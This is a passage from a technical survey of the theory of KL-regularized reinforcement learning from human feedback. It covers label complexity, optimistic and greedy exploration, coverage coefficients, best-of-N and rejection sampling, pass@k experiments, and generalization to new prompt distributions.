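With comparisons instead of ratings, both batches grow by a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the top of the reward range. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters almost always choose a response that is better by a large margin. They prefer it 99.3% of the time at a margin of 5 and 99.8% at a margin of 6, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two margins apart. In the example, 3,000 labels become about 8,200 when $B = 1$, and would become 445,000 when $B = 5$ if $\eta$ and $D^2$ stayed the same. The lower bound for comparisons has no $e^B$ factor, so the factor may be partly an artefact of the proof.

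### Optimism

A learner that updates its policy after every label can do without any assumption about coverage. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such method, KL-UCB (upper confidence bound). In each round, the learner receives a prompt, samples a response from its current policy, receives a rating and refits the reward by least squares. It then adds a margin of error to every reward estimate, with a larger margin for responses that have few labels, and forms the next policy from the result. KL-PCB subtracts a margin instead.

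The reason for the opposite sign is in the proof behind KL-PCB. If the learner never overestimates a reward, the average squared error is largest at $\pi^*$, the start of the path to the learned policy. If the learner never underestimates one, the same covariance argument runs the other way, and the error is largest at the learned policy. With a bonus $b_t$ that exceeds the estimation error,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi_t}\big[\Delta^2\big]\;\le\;4\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\,a\sim\pi_t}\big[b_t^2\big].$$

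The learner samples its next response from $\pi_t$ and receives a label on it, so the analysis does not need to account for a change of distribution. If the estimate for a response is too high, the policy samples that response often, and its bonus shrinks as the labels accumulate.

It remains to bound how long the bonuses can stay large, and this is where the eluder dimension comes in. For the labels collected before round $t$, define

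$$U_t^2(x,a)=\sup_{g,h}\frac{\big(g(x,a)-h(x,a)\big)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\big(g(x_i,a_i)-h(x_i,a_i)\big)^2},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are candidate rewards and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. This is close to the reward-error coefficient $D^2(x,a)$ divided by the number of labels, except that it uses the responses that the learner has actually labelled. It is large when two candidates agree on all the past labels but disagree about the new response. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the largest possible total of $\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ over $T$ rounds, for the worst sequence of prompts and responses. Roughly, it counts how often new responses can surprise a learner who remembers all the old ones. For rewards that are linear in $k$ features, it is of order $k\log T$.

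Theorists measure this kind of learning by regret, which is the sum of the suboptimalities of the policies used in all $T$ rounds. The regret of KL-UCB is at most of order

$$\eta\,d_E\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of failure. For linear rewards it grows only with powers of $\log T$, whereas without a penalty it grows like $\sqrt T$. Dividing by $T$ gives the average suboptimality, so the learner reaches $\varepsilon$ after about $\eta\,d_E\log N/\varepsilon$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. The paper extends the result to multi-step problems, at the cost of further factors in the number of steps and a stronger assumption about the function class.

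The guarantee contains no coverage coefficient, although the reference policy still determines which responses the learner can find. If the learner keeps its optimistic estimates in $[0,1]$, then at $\eta = 5$ an answer with reference probability one in a million appears at most about once in 6,700 samples, however large its bonus. This does not weaken the guarantee because the same limit applies to $\pi^*$.

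*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* determines the regret up to a logarithmic factor for a single prompt with $K$ unrelated responses. The regret of KL-UCB is at most of order $\eta K\log^2T$, and no algorithm can guarantee better than order $\eta K\log T$. The general bound would have given $K^2$ in place of $K$, for the same reason that KL-PCB's general bound counted the entries of a table twice. When $T$ is below about $\eta^2K$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, as it is without a penalty.

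This allows a clean comparison with a fixed dataset. For the same table of rewards, the best worst-case gap from $n$ labels on the reference policy's responses is of order $\eta KC^*/n$. If the learner can choose which responses to label, it is of order $\eta K/n$, up to logarithms. New labels therefore save a factor of $C^*$ in the worst case, which is 60 in the worked example. (The proof that a fixed dataset really needs this factor covers only $C^*$ up to about $e^{\eta/4}$.)

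### Greedy sampling

The bonus in KL-UCB requires a search over pairs of candidate rewards for every possible response, which is impractical for a neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the bonus and uses the fitted reward directly. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, gets a label for which is better, and refits the reward. The regret is still logarithmic in $T$, of order $\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,d_E\log(NT)$, but the bound has an extra factor of $e^{2\eta}$.

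Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension. For ratings, their bound on the regret is of order

$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

and they prove a bound of the same order for Bradley–Terry comparisons. The proof is short. By the quadratic bound, the suboptimality in round $t$ is at most $\eta$ times the average squared error under some intermediate policy. Every policy the learner has used so far has the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta g}$, up to normalization, for some $g$ with values in $[0,1]$, and so does the intermediate policy. The ratio between any two such policies is at most $e^{2\eta}$, with one factor of $e^\eta$ from the exponentials and one from the normalizing constants. So the error under the intermediate policy is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the average error under the $t-1$ past policies, which is of order $\log(NT/\delta)/(t-1)$.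 Summing $1/(t-1)$ over the rounds gives $\log T$.

The factor $e^{2\eta}$ acts as a coverage coefficient. It bounds how much more often the new policy can give a response than the policies that produced the labels, and the penalty guarantees this bound for every reference policy. The two-batch method has the constant $e^4$ instead because it first collects enough data to estimate every reward accurately.

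The table compares the label counts at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ when $D^2$ and $d_E$ are both 100. It leaves out constants, logarithms of $T$ and the common factor $\log N$.

| Method | Count | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 5$ | $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference responses only, using $D^2$ | $\eta D^2/\varepsilon$ | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Reference responses only, greedy | $\eta e^{\eta}/\varepsilon$ | 270 | 74,000 | $2.2\times10^7$ |
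| Two batches | $\eta^2D^2+\eta/\varepsilon$ | 200 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Optimism | $\eta d_E/\varepsilon$ | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Greedy sampling with new labels | $\eta e^{2\eta}/\varepsilon$ | 740 | $1.1\times10^7$ | $4.9\times10^{11}$ |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the greedy bound is better than the optimistic one when $e^{2\eta}\log T$ is below the eluder dimension $d_E$. With $T = 10{,}000$, $d_E$ must exceed about 70 at $\eta = 1$ and about 200,000 at $\eta = 5$. The eluder dimension can be very large for rich function classes, so greedy sampling may have the better guarantee for a neural network under a strong penalty. At the $\eta$ of about 33 that Ziegler and colleagues used, $e^{2\eta}$ is about $10^{28}$, and the greedy bound is too large to be useful.

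In the greedy rows, collecting new labels from the improving policy has a worse guarantee than labelling only reference responses. This is because the reference policy is within a factor of $e^\eta$ of every policy the learner might use, but two such policies can differ by a factor of $e^{2\eta}$. The theorems for greedy sampling therefore do not show that new labels help a greedy learner find a good final policy. New labels do give the learner lower regret while collecting data, which matters if users see the responses being labelled.

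The optimism row can also mislead, because the table compares upper bounds. For tabular rewards, Ji and colleagues removed the extra factor, and the counts for optimism and two batches then agree up to logarithms for small $\varepsilon$. Nobody has shown whether $d_E$ is necessary for general reward classes. If one terrible response raises $D^2$ to a million, the two-batch count at $\eta = 5$ rises to 25 million, while the optimism count doesn't change as long as $d_E$ stays at 100.

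### How a greedy learner gets stuck

With a fixed dataset, a greedy learner does badly when labels overrate a response by chance. When it can collect new labels, it soon corrects that error, and the danger is instead that a label underrates a response by chance.

Suppose a prompt has two answers, each with reference probability 0.5. The learner knows that answer A has reward 0.5. Answer B is right 90% of the time, but its first label happens to be 0, so the learner estimates its reward as 0. At $\eta = 5$, the learner still picks B 7.6% of the time, or about once in 13 rounds. At $\eta = 20$, it picks B about once in 22,000 rounds and loses about 0.4 in expected reward per round until then. An optimistic learner would try B again almost at once because its exploration bonus is still large after one label.

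This happens with probability 10%, and the expected wait grows like $e^{\eta/2}$. Greedy learners that treat responses as unrelated can therefore face an exponentially long wait, although the growth in this example is much slower than the $e^{2\eta}$ in the bound.

Simulations are consistent with this. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* used six possible responses and $\eta = 1$, and found that greedy sampling learned at a very similar rate to optimism, with slightly higher regret. Wang and colleagues varied $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000 on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, over 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than KL-UCB at small and moderate $\eta$, but higher regret when $\eta$ was large.

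With nine prompt-response pairs, the eluder dimension is at most about 70, so the bounds favour greedy sampling only up to about $\eta = 1$. If greedy sampling kept its advantage in the experiment well beyond that, the bound is too pessimistic for easy problems. KL-UCB's bonuses may also be larger than necessary, which increases regret in a problem with so little to explore.

When preferences need not follow any reward function, the exponentials are larger. The original analysis of greedy sampling in that setting had a term of order $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$, as Wang and colleagues work out from its appendix. They reduce the dependence to $\eta\,e^{\eta}$ in a bound that depends on the eluder dimension, or to $\eta\,e^{3\eta}\log T$ in one that does not. At $\eta = 5$, $e^{9\eta}$ is about $3\times10^{19}$ and $e^\eta$ is about 148.

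### When no candidate reward is right

All these guarantees assume that the true reward is in the candidate class. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) drops this assumption and measures how far the true reward is from the class at each prompt and response.

The version of the quadratic bound with $\eta/2$ implies that if the best candidate differs from the true reward by at most $\zeta$ at every response, the policy built from it is at most $\eta\zeta^2/2$ below the optimum. With $\zeta = 0.1$, that limit is 0.025 at $\eta = 5$ and about 0.17 at $\eta = 33$. More labels can help the learner find the best candidate, but they can't reduce that candidate's error.

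## Finding good responses by sampling

The label counts so far do not include the work of turning a reward function into the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta R}$. In practice, the learner has to generate responses until some of them are good, and the number it must generate depends on coverage even when the reward is fully known.

### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

Rejection sampling draws exactly from $\pi^*$ using only the reference policy and the reward function. The learner draws a response $a$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and keeps it with probability $e^{\eta(R(x,a)-R_{\max}(x))}$, where $R_{\max}(x)$ is, as before, the highest reward among responses the reference policy can produce. If it rejects the response, it draws again. By the earlier formula, the average probability of keeping a draw is $1/C^*(x)$, where $C^*(x)$ is the largest ratio $\pi^*(a|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$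 at the prompt, so an accepted response takes $C^*(x)$ draws on average. In the worked example at $\eta = 5$, the learner always keeps the right answer and keeps a wrong one with probability $e^{-5}\approx 0.0067$. It keeps about one draw in 60, and 60% of the responses it keeps are right.

Best-of-N is a simpler method, in which the learner draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Here $N$ is the number of draws, not the number of candidate reward functions. If the reference policy gives the right answer with probability $p$, best-of-N returns it with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so it needs about $\frac1p\log\frac1\delta$ draws to fail with probability at most $\delta$.

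| Reference probability of the right answer | Draws per accepted response at $\eta = 10$ | Chance that the accepted response is right | Best-of-N draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.996 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 6,878 | 0.69 | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 21,552 | 0.022 | 3 million |

At $\eta = 5$, rejection sampling and best-of-92 are both right 60% of the time, and both use 60 draws on average if best-of-92 stops at its first right answer. Each draw is right with probability $p$, so any method that stops at the first right answer and succeeds with probability $q$ uses $q/p$ draws on average, which is the probability ratio again.

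Both methods need a score for every draw. A learned reward model or a program that checks mathematics answers can provide scores using only computation, but if people do the scoring, they must label every draw. Both methods also repeat the sampling and scoring each time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning moves this work into training, after which the model can give a good answer in one draw.

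### Coverage as a lower limit on computation

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines whether a cleverer learner can avoid drawing about $C^*$ responses, and counts labels and generated responses separately. There are too many possible responses to list, so the learner can obtain one only by querying a sampling oracle. A weak oracle draws from the reference policy at a prompt the learner chooses, while a strong oracle can draw from any policy in the learner's class. The learner sees a response's feature vector only when it draws that response. The class contains the policies proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta\,\theta\cdot\phi}$ for different weight vectors $\theta$, which is the form that linear rewards produce.

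In this setting, a learner may need only a few labels even when coverage is poor. XPO, a 2024 algorithm by Xie and colleagues, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss and needs order $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels for $k$ features, a bound with no coverage coefficient. But nobody knows how to minimize the loss efficiently once the bonus is added. Online DPO without the bonus is easy to run, but in the worst case it needs at least order $\min(C^*, e^\eta)$ labels, because nothing in its loss encourages trying responses that its current policy rarely gives.

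Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm fully escapes the cost of poor coverage. With rewards in $[0,1]$, an algorithm either labels at least an eighth of all possible responses or, on some problem, draws at least order

$$\min\Big\{C^*,\;e^{\eta/2},\;e^{k/(2\eta^2)}\Big\}$$

responses. The bound holds even with the strong oracle. The hard problem has one prompt and one hidden response with a high reward. A policy in the class gives that response often only if its weight vector points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search over directions, which takes exponentially many draws in $k$, or it can draw from the reference policy until the response turns up, which takes about $C^*$.

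Once $k$ is at least $\eta^3$, the bound is the smaller of $C^*$ and $e^{\eta/2}$. At $\eta = 5$, $e^{\eta/2}$ is about 12, so the theorem does not show that a problem with $C^* = 60$ requires 60 draws. At the $\eta$ of about 33 that Ziegler and colleagues used, $e^{\eta/2}$ is about 15 million.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses few labels and whose number of draws grows in proportion to $C^*$. The learner needs an upper bound on $C^*$ to run it.

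1. Take a new prompt and draw many pairs of responses from the reference policy. For each pair, subtract one feature vector from the other and compute the leverage of the difference, relative to the pairs already labelled.
2. As soon as a pair's leverage exceeds a threshold, buy ratings for both responses, add them to the dataset and go to the next prompt. If no pair exceeds it, go to the next prompt without buying any. The labelled pairs form the "spanner".
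3. After a set number of prompts, fit a linear reward function to all the labelled pairs.
4. Take a new prompt and draw a comparison response from the reference policy. Estimate how much better or worse every other response is, but set the estimate to zero wherever the leverage is above the threshold.
5. Use rejection sampling to draw a response from the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{estimate}}$. Buy ratings for this response and the comparison response, and return to step 3.
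6. After the last round, output one of the policies from step 5, chosen at random.

The second step lets the learner draw as many pairs as it needs to find the rare responses that $\pi^*$ favours, without increasing the number of labels. This works because, with $k$ features, only a limited number of pairs can have high leverage when they arrive.

The fourth step limits the number of draws that rejection sampling needs. If the learner overestimated a response it had little information about, the resulting policy's ratio to the reference could far exceed $C^*$, and each accepted response would take proportionally more draws. Setting uncertain estimates to zero leaves only estimates that are accurate to within about $1/\eta$. The two-batch method from the previous section needs this accuracy at every response, but SpannerSampling needs it only where the spanner provides enough information.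 For most prompts and comparison responses, the ratio then stays within a constant factor of $C^*$.

Up to logarithmic factors, SpannerSampling needs on the order of $\eta k^2/\varepsilon$ labels when $\varepsilon\le 1/\eta$, and this number does not depend on any coverage coefficient. The number of draws is of order $C^*\eta^2$ times the square of the number of labels. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the powers in this formula. With $k = 10$, $\eta = 5$, $C^* = 60$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the algorithm would need about 50,000 labels and nearly 4 trillion draws, ignoring constants and logarithms.

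The constants further increase the number of draws. To be safe, the rejection sampler allows for a ratio of about $59\,C^*$. With a failure probability of one in 1,000, it draws about 118,000 responses to estimate the normalizing constant for a single prompt, compared with an ideal total of 60. The final policy uses the same sampler, so every answer it gives to a user requires on the order of $C^*$ draws, up to logarithms.

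### Exploring through the training loss alone

Developers would prefer to change the training loss and leave the sampling alone, as XPO does. Foster and colleagues prove that this cannot be efficient in general. No algorithm that requests labels only on responses drawn from policies in the class can both use a number of labels polynomial in $k$, $\eta$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and run in time polynomial in $k$, $e^\eta$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This result covers any method that chooses its next policy by minimizing a loss over the class, whatever the loss.

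The proof encodes a hard logic problem in the features. Each response stands for a clause in a formula, and the best weight vector encodes an assignment of true and false values to the variables that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A policy in the class almost always gives a useless response unless its weight vector already encodes a good assignment. The result assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that problems of this kind take exponential time.

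SpannerSampling avoids this obstacle because it labels filtered responses, which do not come from a policy in the class. Greedy sampling draws from policies in the class and is easy to run. This does not contradict the theorem, which rules out only algorithms that use few labels, because the bounds on greedy sampling's label count grow like $e^{2\eta}$.

A learner can also explore within a response. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coefficient as the largest ratio between the probabilities that $\pi^*$ and the reference policy give to the next token. This coefficient can be 2 when the ratio for a whole response of $H$ tokens is $2^H$. With rewards in $[0,1]$, the cap $C^*\le e^\eta$ still applies, so a whole-response ratio of $2^{200}$ requires $\eta$ of at least 139. Their multi-step version of SpannerSampling needs a number of draws polynomial in the token-level coefficient. It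 assumes that the next-token probabilities of $\pi^*$ also have the linear form, which does not follow from linear rewards.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, avoid the sensitivity of $C^*$ to a single prompt with a measure that counts how often coverage is bad. For a target policy $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, the coverage profile at level $M$ is

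$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x\sim d,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\hat\pi(a|x)}\ge M\Big].$$

This is the share of the target policy's responses that the model gives at most $1/M$ as often as the target does. Smaller values are better. In the earlier example with one badly covered prompt among 10,000, $\mathrm{Cov}_3(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is only about 0.00007.

The profile determines how well best-of-N can do. Chen and colleagues show that if $\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\le\frac12$ and $N\ge 2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the average reward of best-of-N is at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$ below that of $\pi$. Conversely, for any $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ there is a reward function for which best-of-N falls short of $\pi$ by at least $\frac12\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. This reward is 1 for responses whose ratio is at least $2N$ and 0 for the rest. $\hat\pi$ produces these responses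 at most $1/(2N)$ as often as $\pi$ does, so the probability that $N$ draws include one is at most half the probability that $\pi$ produces one.

The second result is for the worst-case reward function. In the earlier example of an answer with a million phrasings, a policy that always gives one particular phrasing has a ratio of ten million, yet best-of-30 finds some acceptable phrasing 96% of the time. Similarly, Chen and colleagues point out that if only the final answer to a reasoning problem matters, covering the answers is enough, and this is never harder than covering complete chains of reasoning.

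### Which pretraining gives good coverage?

Developers train the base model to minimize cross-entropy, the average of $\log(1/\hat\pi)$ over the training text. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the data distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ to the model. A small divergence guarantees good coverage, since

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log M-1+1/M}.$$

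The same inequality holds for any pair of policies, and it can be nearly tight. In the worked example at $\eta = 5$, the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference policy is 2.09, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{59}$ is at most 0.68, and its true value is 0.60.

The bound is impractical for long text. It implies that best-of-N needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ draws, and the KL divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ implies $e^{100}$ draws.

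Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is usually much better than this. Suppose one response in 10,000 in the data distribution is of a rare kind, and the training set has 5,000 examples. There is about a 61% chance that the rare kind never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is at most 0.0001 at every level $M\ge2$, because the model fails only on that rare kind.

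Their main theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that some model in the class $\Pi$ matches the data distribution. For a finite class and $n$ training examples, the model with the highest likelihood satisfies, up to constants and for $M\ge 8$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n\,\log M}+\frac{\log|\Pi_M|+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\Pi_M$ is a coarse summary of the class that treats two models as the same if their probabilities never differ by more than a small power of $M$. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the text. The proof uses the fact that a model loses at least $\log M$ of log-likelihood on every training example to which it gives $M$ times too little probability. A model that does this often cannot have the highest likelihood.

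Experiments with small transformers that search for paths through graphs illustrate the difference between KL divergence and coverage. In one experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule for choosing among valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the model could not tell the two kinds apart. The KL divergence improved throughout fine-tuning, but coverage got worse in the second half because the model put less probability on correct paths for the rarer kind of graph. For large $N$, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than the KL divergence did. Choosing a starting checkpoint by cross-entropy can therefore be a mistake, and the paper proposes selecting checkpoints by pairwise comparisons of coverage instead. Because the tasks were designed to separate the two measures, the experiment shows that they can diverge but not how often they do in large models.

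### Success within k attempts

The closest measurement on real language models is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts (here $k$ counts attempts, not features). If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p(x)$ per attempt, its pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p(x))^k$ over problems. A policy that is always right has a ratio of at least $1/p(x)$ on problem $x$. For the policy that attains this minimum, the coverage profile at level $M$ is the share of problems with $p(x)\le 1/M$. A pass@k curve therefore directly measures a smoothed version of this profile.

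Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They tested mathematics, code and problems with images, using starting models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one at $k = 128$. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition.

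Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved in under 5% of attempts, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Results were similar for code generation, where tests are hard to pass by luck.

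These experiments support the idea that training mostly amplifies what the base model can already do, but they do not test the theorems about KL regularization. Most of the training runs had no KL penalty, and none involved reward estimation, because the checker gives the true reward.

The results also differ from what the theory predicts for the regularized optimum. With a right-or-wrong reward, $\pi^*$ gives right answers with probability $p\,e^\eta/(p\,e^\eta+1-p)$, which is never below the reference policy's success rate $p$. Its pass@k is therefore at least that of the reference policy for every $k$, so it could not produce the crossing that Yue and colleagues observed. Training must have lowered the success rate on some problems while raising it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises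 from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 51%. In one run, Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with weight 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same as without the penalty but made pass@128 much lower.

Pass@k can also miss problems that a model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 samples, so a model may still have a nonzero probability of solving the problems that these experiments count as unsolved.

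*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test because it varies coverage deliberately. It uses supervised fine-tuning to raise or lower the probability that a model produces a particular target string, then trains the model with a sparse reward, which gives no credit for partial progress. The starting probability strongly affected whether training worked, and neither the models with the lowered probability nor the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model ever learned. The sampling argument predicts this. If a string has probability one in a million, 100,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of producing it, and without a success there is no reward to learn from.

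### Going beyond the base model

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which takes its title from Yue and colleagues, argues that the base model does not set the limit, because training that follows a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

A gain on problems that the base model almost never solves would not contradict the theorems. With enough samples, even an answer of probability 0.0001 turns up, and at $\eta = 20$ the regularized optimum puts nearly all its probability on that answer. A curriculum can also shorten the search. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts but an easier one 1% of the time. Suppose also that training on the easier problem raises the success rate on an intermediate one to 1%, and that training on the intermediate problem does the same for the hard one. The learner then finds its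 first success at each stage after about 100 draws, instead of needing about a million on the hard problem. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues does not rule this out, because the problem used to prove it has a single prompt and no easier version to learn from.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that existing theory offers little guidance on which algorithms make the best use of a base model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse the update rule that practical methods build on, which raises the probability of a sampled response when its reward is 1. Their model is linear in fixed features, each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the correct next token scores higher than every other token by a margin $\gamma$ under some ideal weight vector. They include no KL penalty.

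If the base model gives the correct response to a prompt with probability $\alpha$, a version of this method raises that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

reward checks, up to logarithms. Poor coverage adds to the cost instead of multiplying it, as in the two-batch method. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 20,000 checks at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 100 million at $\alpha = 10^{-6}$.

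When the base model is hardly more likely to give a response than a uniform random guess, $1/\alpha$ grows exponentially with the response's length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that this barrier also limits the average error over all prompts. In the worst case, any method that learns from final outcomes may need exponentially many checks to improve significantly on a base model trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method.

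Checking intermediate steps removes the barrier in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theoretical model. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the language model gets each one right 60% of the time. A complete solution is right with probability 0.006, so the learner needs about 165 full attempts, or 1,650 steps, to find one. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about 17 steps. They prove that with a check after every token, the number of checks grows only linearly with length. In their experiments, step-by-step rewards raised the average success rate on prompts that the base model had almost no chance of answering, while outcome rewards left it at zero.

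## What the results say about prompts not in the training data

Zhao, Ye and colleagues say that good coverage by the reference policy lets the learned reward "generalize well to unseen contexts (prompts) and actions (responses)". The claim about prompts rests on the definition of the reward-error coefficient $D^2$, which takes a maximum over every prompt, including those that the training distribution $d$ never produces. If $D^2$ is finite, candidate rewards that agree on the training data also agree on new prompts. The theorem assumes that $D^2$ is finite rather than deriving this from properties of the reference policy.

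The probability ratios could not support the claim, because the paper takes them only over prompts from $d$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues also cite practical evidence that best-of-N sampling from the reference policy competes with well-tuned reinforcement learning in open-ended conversation, and that reference models solve most mathematics problems within several attempts. Both findings concern the responses a model can produce, and provide little evidence about whether a reward model trained on some prompts correctly scores responses to other prompts.

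What the theory guarantees for a new prompt depends on where the prompt comes from.

### New prompts from the same distribution

Suboptimality is an average over the prompt distribution $d$, so it includes prompts that are not in the training data. On a new prompt drawn from $d$, a policy with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is on average 0.01 worse than the optimal policy.

A single prompt can be much worse. Write $\mathrm{gap}(x) = \frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for the loss at prompt $x$. It is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

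$$\Pr_{x\sim d}\big[\mathrm{gap}(x)\ge t\big]\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{t}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at most 10% of prompts lose 0.1 or more, and at most 6% lose 0.17, the reference policy's loss in the worked example at $\eta = 5$. If every prompt looks like that example, a learner can lose nothing on 94% of prompts, keep the reference policy on the other 6%, and still meet the guarantee. The theorem allows those 6% to share a topic, in which case training does nothing for the people who ask about it.

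An average gap of at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that $\mathrm{gap}(x)\le\varepsilon/d(x)$ for a particular prompt $x$. If the prompt makes up one in 10,000 draws, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires $\varepsilon = 0.00001$. At the fast rate, that takes 1,000 times as many labels as $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Whether a learner can do well on unseen prompts depends on the reward class. If the class is a table, with a separate reward for each prompt and response, the learner can't do well on them, and its average error becomes small only when unseen prompts become rare. This is why the number of prompts $S$ appears in the tabular rate of Ji and colleagues. Real prompts seldom repeat word for word, so the tabular guarantee is of almost no use for a chatbot.

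A developer can measure average performance on fresh prompts from $d$, and here too the number of prompts matters most. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse an evaluation with $n$ prompts and $K$ sampled responses to each. They score the responses with the learned reward minus the KL penalty, and cap the logarithm of the probability ratio at $\pm\tau$, as training software often does. With probability $1-\delta$, the measured average is within

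$$\Big(1+\frac{2\tau}{\eta}\Big)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)$$

of its expected value. If the policy follows the closed form and the reward estimate stays in $[0,1]$, the log-ratio always lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. A cap of $\tau=\eta$ then changes nothing, and the first factor is 3. With 10,000 responses and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.18 for 1,000 prompts with ten responses each, and 0.09 for 10,000 prompts with one each.

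Tang and colleagues conclude that one response per prompt is best if every response takes the same amount of compute. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating another response, their formula gives four responses per prompt. More prompts reduce only the sampling error and do not reveal mistakes in the reward model.

### A different mix of prompts

Suppose that users' prompts come from another distribution $d'$. The optimal policy does not change, because $\pi^*$ at a prompt depends only on the rewards and reference probabilities there. Since the gap is never negative,

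$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d'}\,\mathrm{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\Big[\frac{d'(x)}{d(x)}\,\mathrm{gap}(x)\Big]\;\le\;W\,\varepsilon, \qquad W=\max_x\frac{d'(x)}{d(x)} .$$

For example, suppose coding questions make up 2% of the training prompts and 40% of users' prompts, and the distribution within coding questions and within all other questions is the same in both. Then $W = 20$, and a guarantee that the loss is at most 0.01 on the training prompts becomes a guarantee of at most 0.2 on users' prompts, which is worse than keeping the reference policy in the worked example. The loss reaches this bound if it all falls on coding questions, since a loss of 0.5 on each of them averages 0.01 over the training prompts and 0.2 over users' prompts.

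Getting back to 0.01 takes 20 times as many labels at the fast rate. The factor is also 20 at the slow rate, because $W$ can go inside the square root, as the response ratio $C$ did. Without that step, aiming for $\varepsilon/20$ would take 400 times as many. Changing the training prompts instead requires far fewer extra labels. If half of them are coding questions, the ratios are 0.8 for coding and 1.2 for everything else, so $W$ is only 1.2.

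$W$ can also be too pessimistic, because it ignores the reward class. The proof for KL-PCB, the pessimistic algorithm of Zhao, Ji and colleagues, works separately at each prompt, so it also covers the new mix:

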